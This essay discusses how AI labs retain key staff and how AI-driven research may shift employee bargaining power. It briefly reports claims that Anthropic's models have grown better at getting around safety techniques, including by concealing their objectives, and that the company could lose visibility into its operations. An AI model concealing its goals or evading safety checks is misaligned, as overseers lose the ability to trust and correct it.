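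The bonus has other weaknesses. A rival with enough money can match it, and if a whole group's bonuses fall due on the same date, it becomes easier for the group to leave together then. Documentation works less well for knowledge that is hard to write down. Labs may also hesitate to document their most valuable methods, since a thorough manual is easy to steal.

It makes sense to keep a close-knit team together and add newcomers gradually while the existing members are still there. Jaravel and his colleagues found that the value of working together grows with experience, so a lab can't rebuild it quickly after people leave.

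Key-person clauses protect investors more than companies. Under a typical clause, a fund must stop making new investments if named managers leave, or a lender can demand repayment if a founder leaves. An AI lab that agreed to such a clause would make its chief executive harder to remove, because dismissal would also cut off its funding. Key-person insurance is less dangerous, but it normally pays out only for death or disability, so it would not have covered Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI or the loss of xAI's co-founders.

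### When AI does more of the research

Staff have power over a company because their work is hard to replace, and AI is replacing some of it. According to the filing Nolan quoted, Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Mowshowitz described this as the core of the business plan, saying that Anthropic wants AI to improve AI and claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

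In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Elon Musk that their ability to resign would count for less as OpenAI got closer to AGI. In 2023 OpenAI's board still needed people to run the company's models and computers. A petition signed by most of a lab's programmers would put less pressure on the lab if its models could continue much of the research without them.

However, the people who direct the models could become more powerful. If a lab has 100 researchers who each contribute 1% of its output, and replacing one takes six months, it loses half a percent of a year's output when one resigns. If AI agents instead do most of the work under the direction of 20 people, who each account for 5%, the same delay means a loss of 2.5%, five times as much. But if anyone competent can take over the agents within a week, the loss is only about 0.1%, and each of the 20 has less leverage than each of the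 100 did.

The outcome therefore depends on how hard it is to direct and check the agents' work. Anthropic's warnings suggest it may be quite hard. According to Nolan, the company told investors that it could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude, and that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. A researcher who can tell when a model's results are wrong, or when the model is hiding something, would be hard to replace with another copy of the same model.

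AI might also make labs less dependent on knowledge that only a few people have. Agents can record every experiment they run, including the failures that people rarely write up, and a newcomer could ask a model to search those records. That would help a lab whose best engineer resigned, but it would help less if the lab had lost the person its investors trusted, or a team whose members knew when to believe one another.

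Over the next few years, most staff will probably lose bargaining power while a few gain it. This would weaken the kind of pressure that employees at OpenAI and Google have applied, which relied on large numbers. It could also make a lab more fragile, since a rival could do it serious harm by hiring only a handful of people.

Anthropic's employees will still be able to vote on certain limited matters through Class E stock, which the co-founders do not receive. If AI lets Anthropic manage with a much smaller staff, fewer people will hold those votes.
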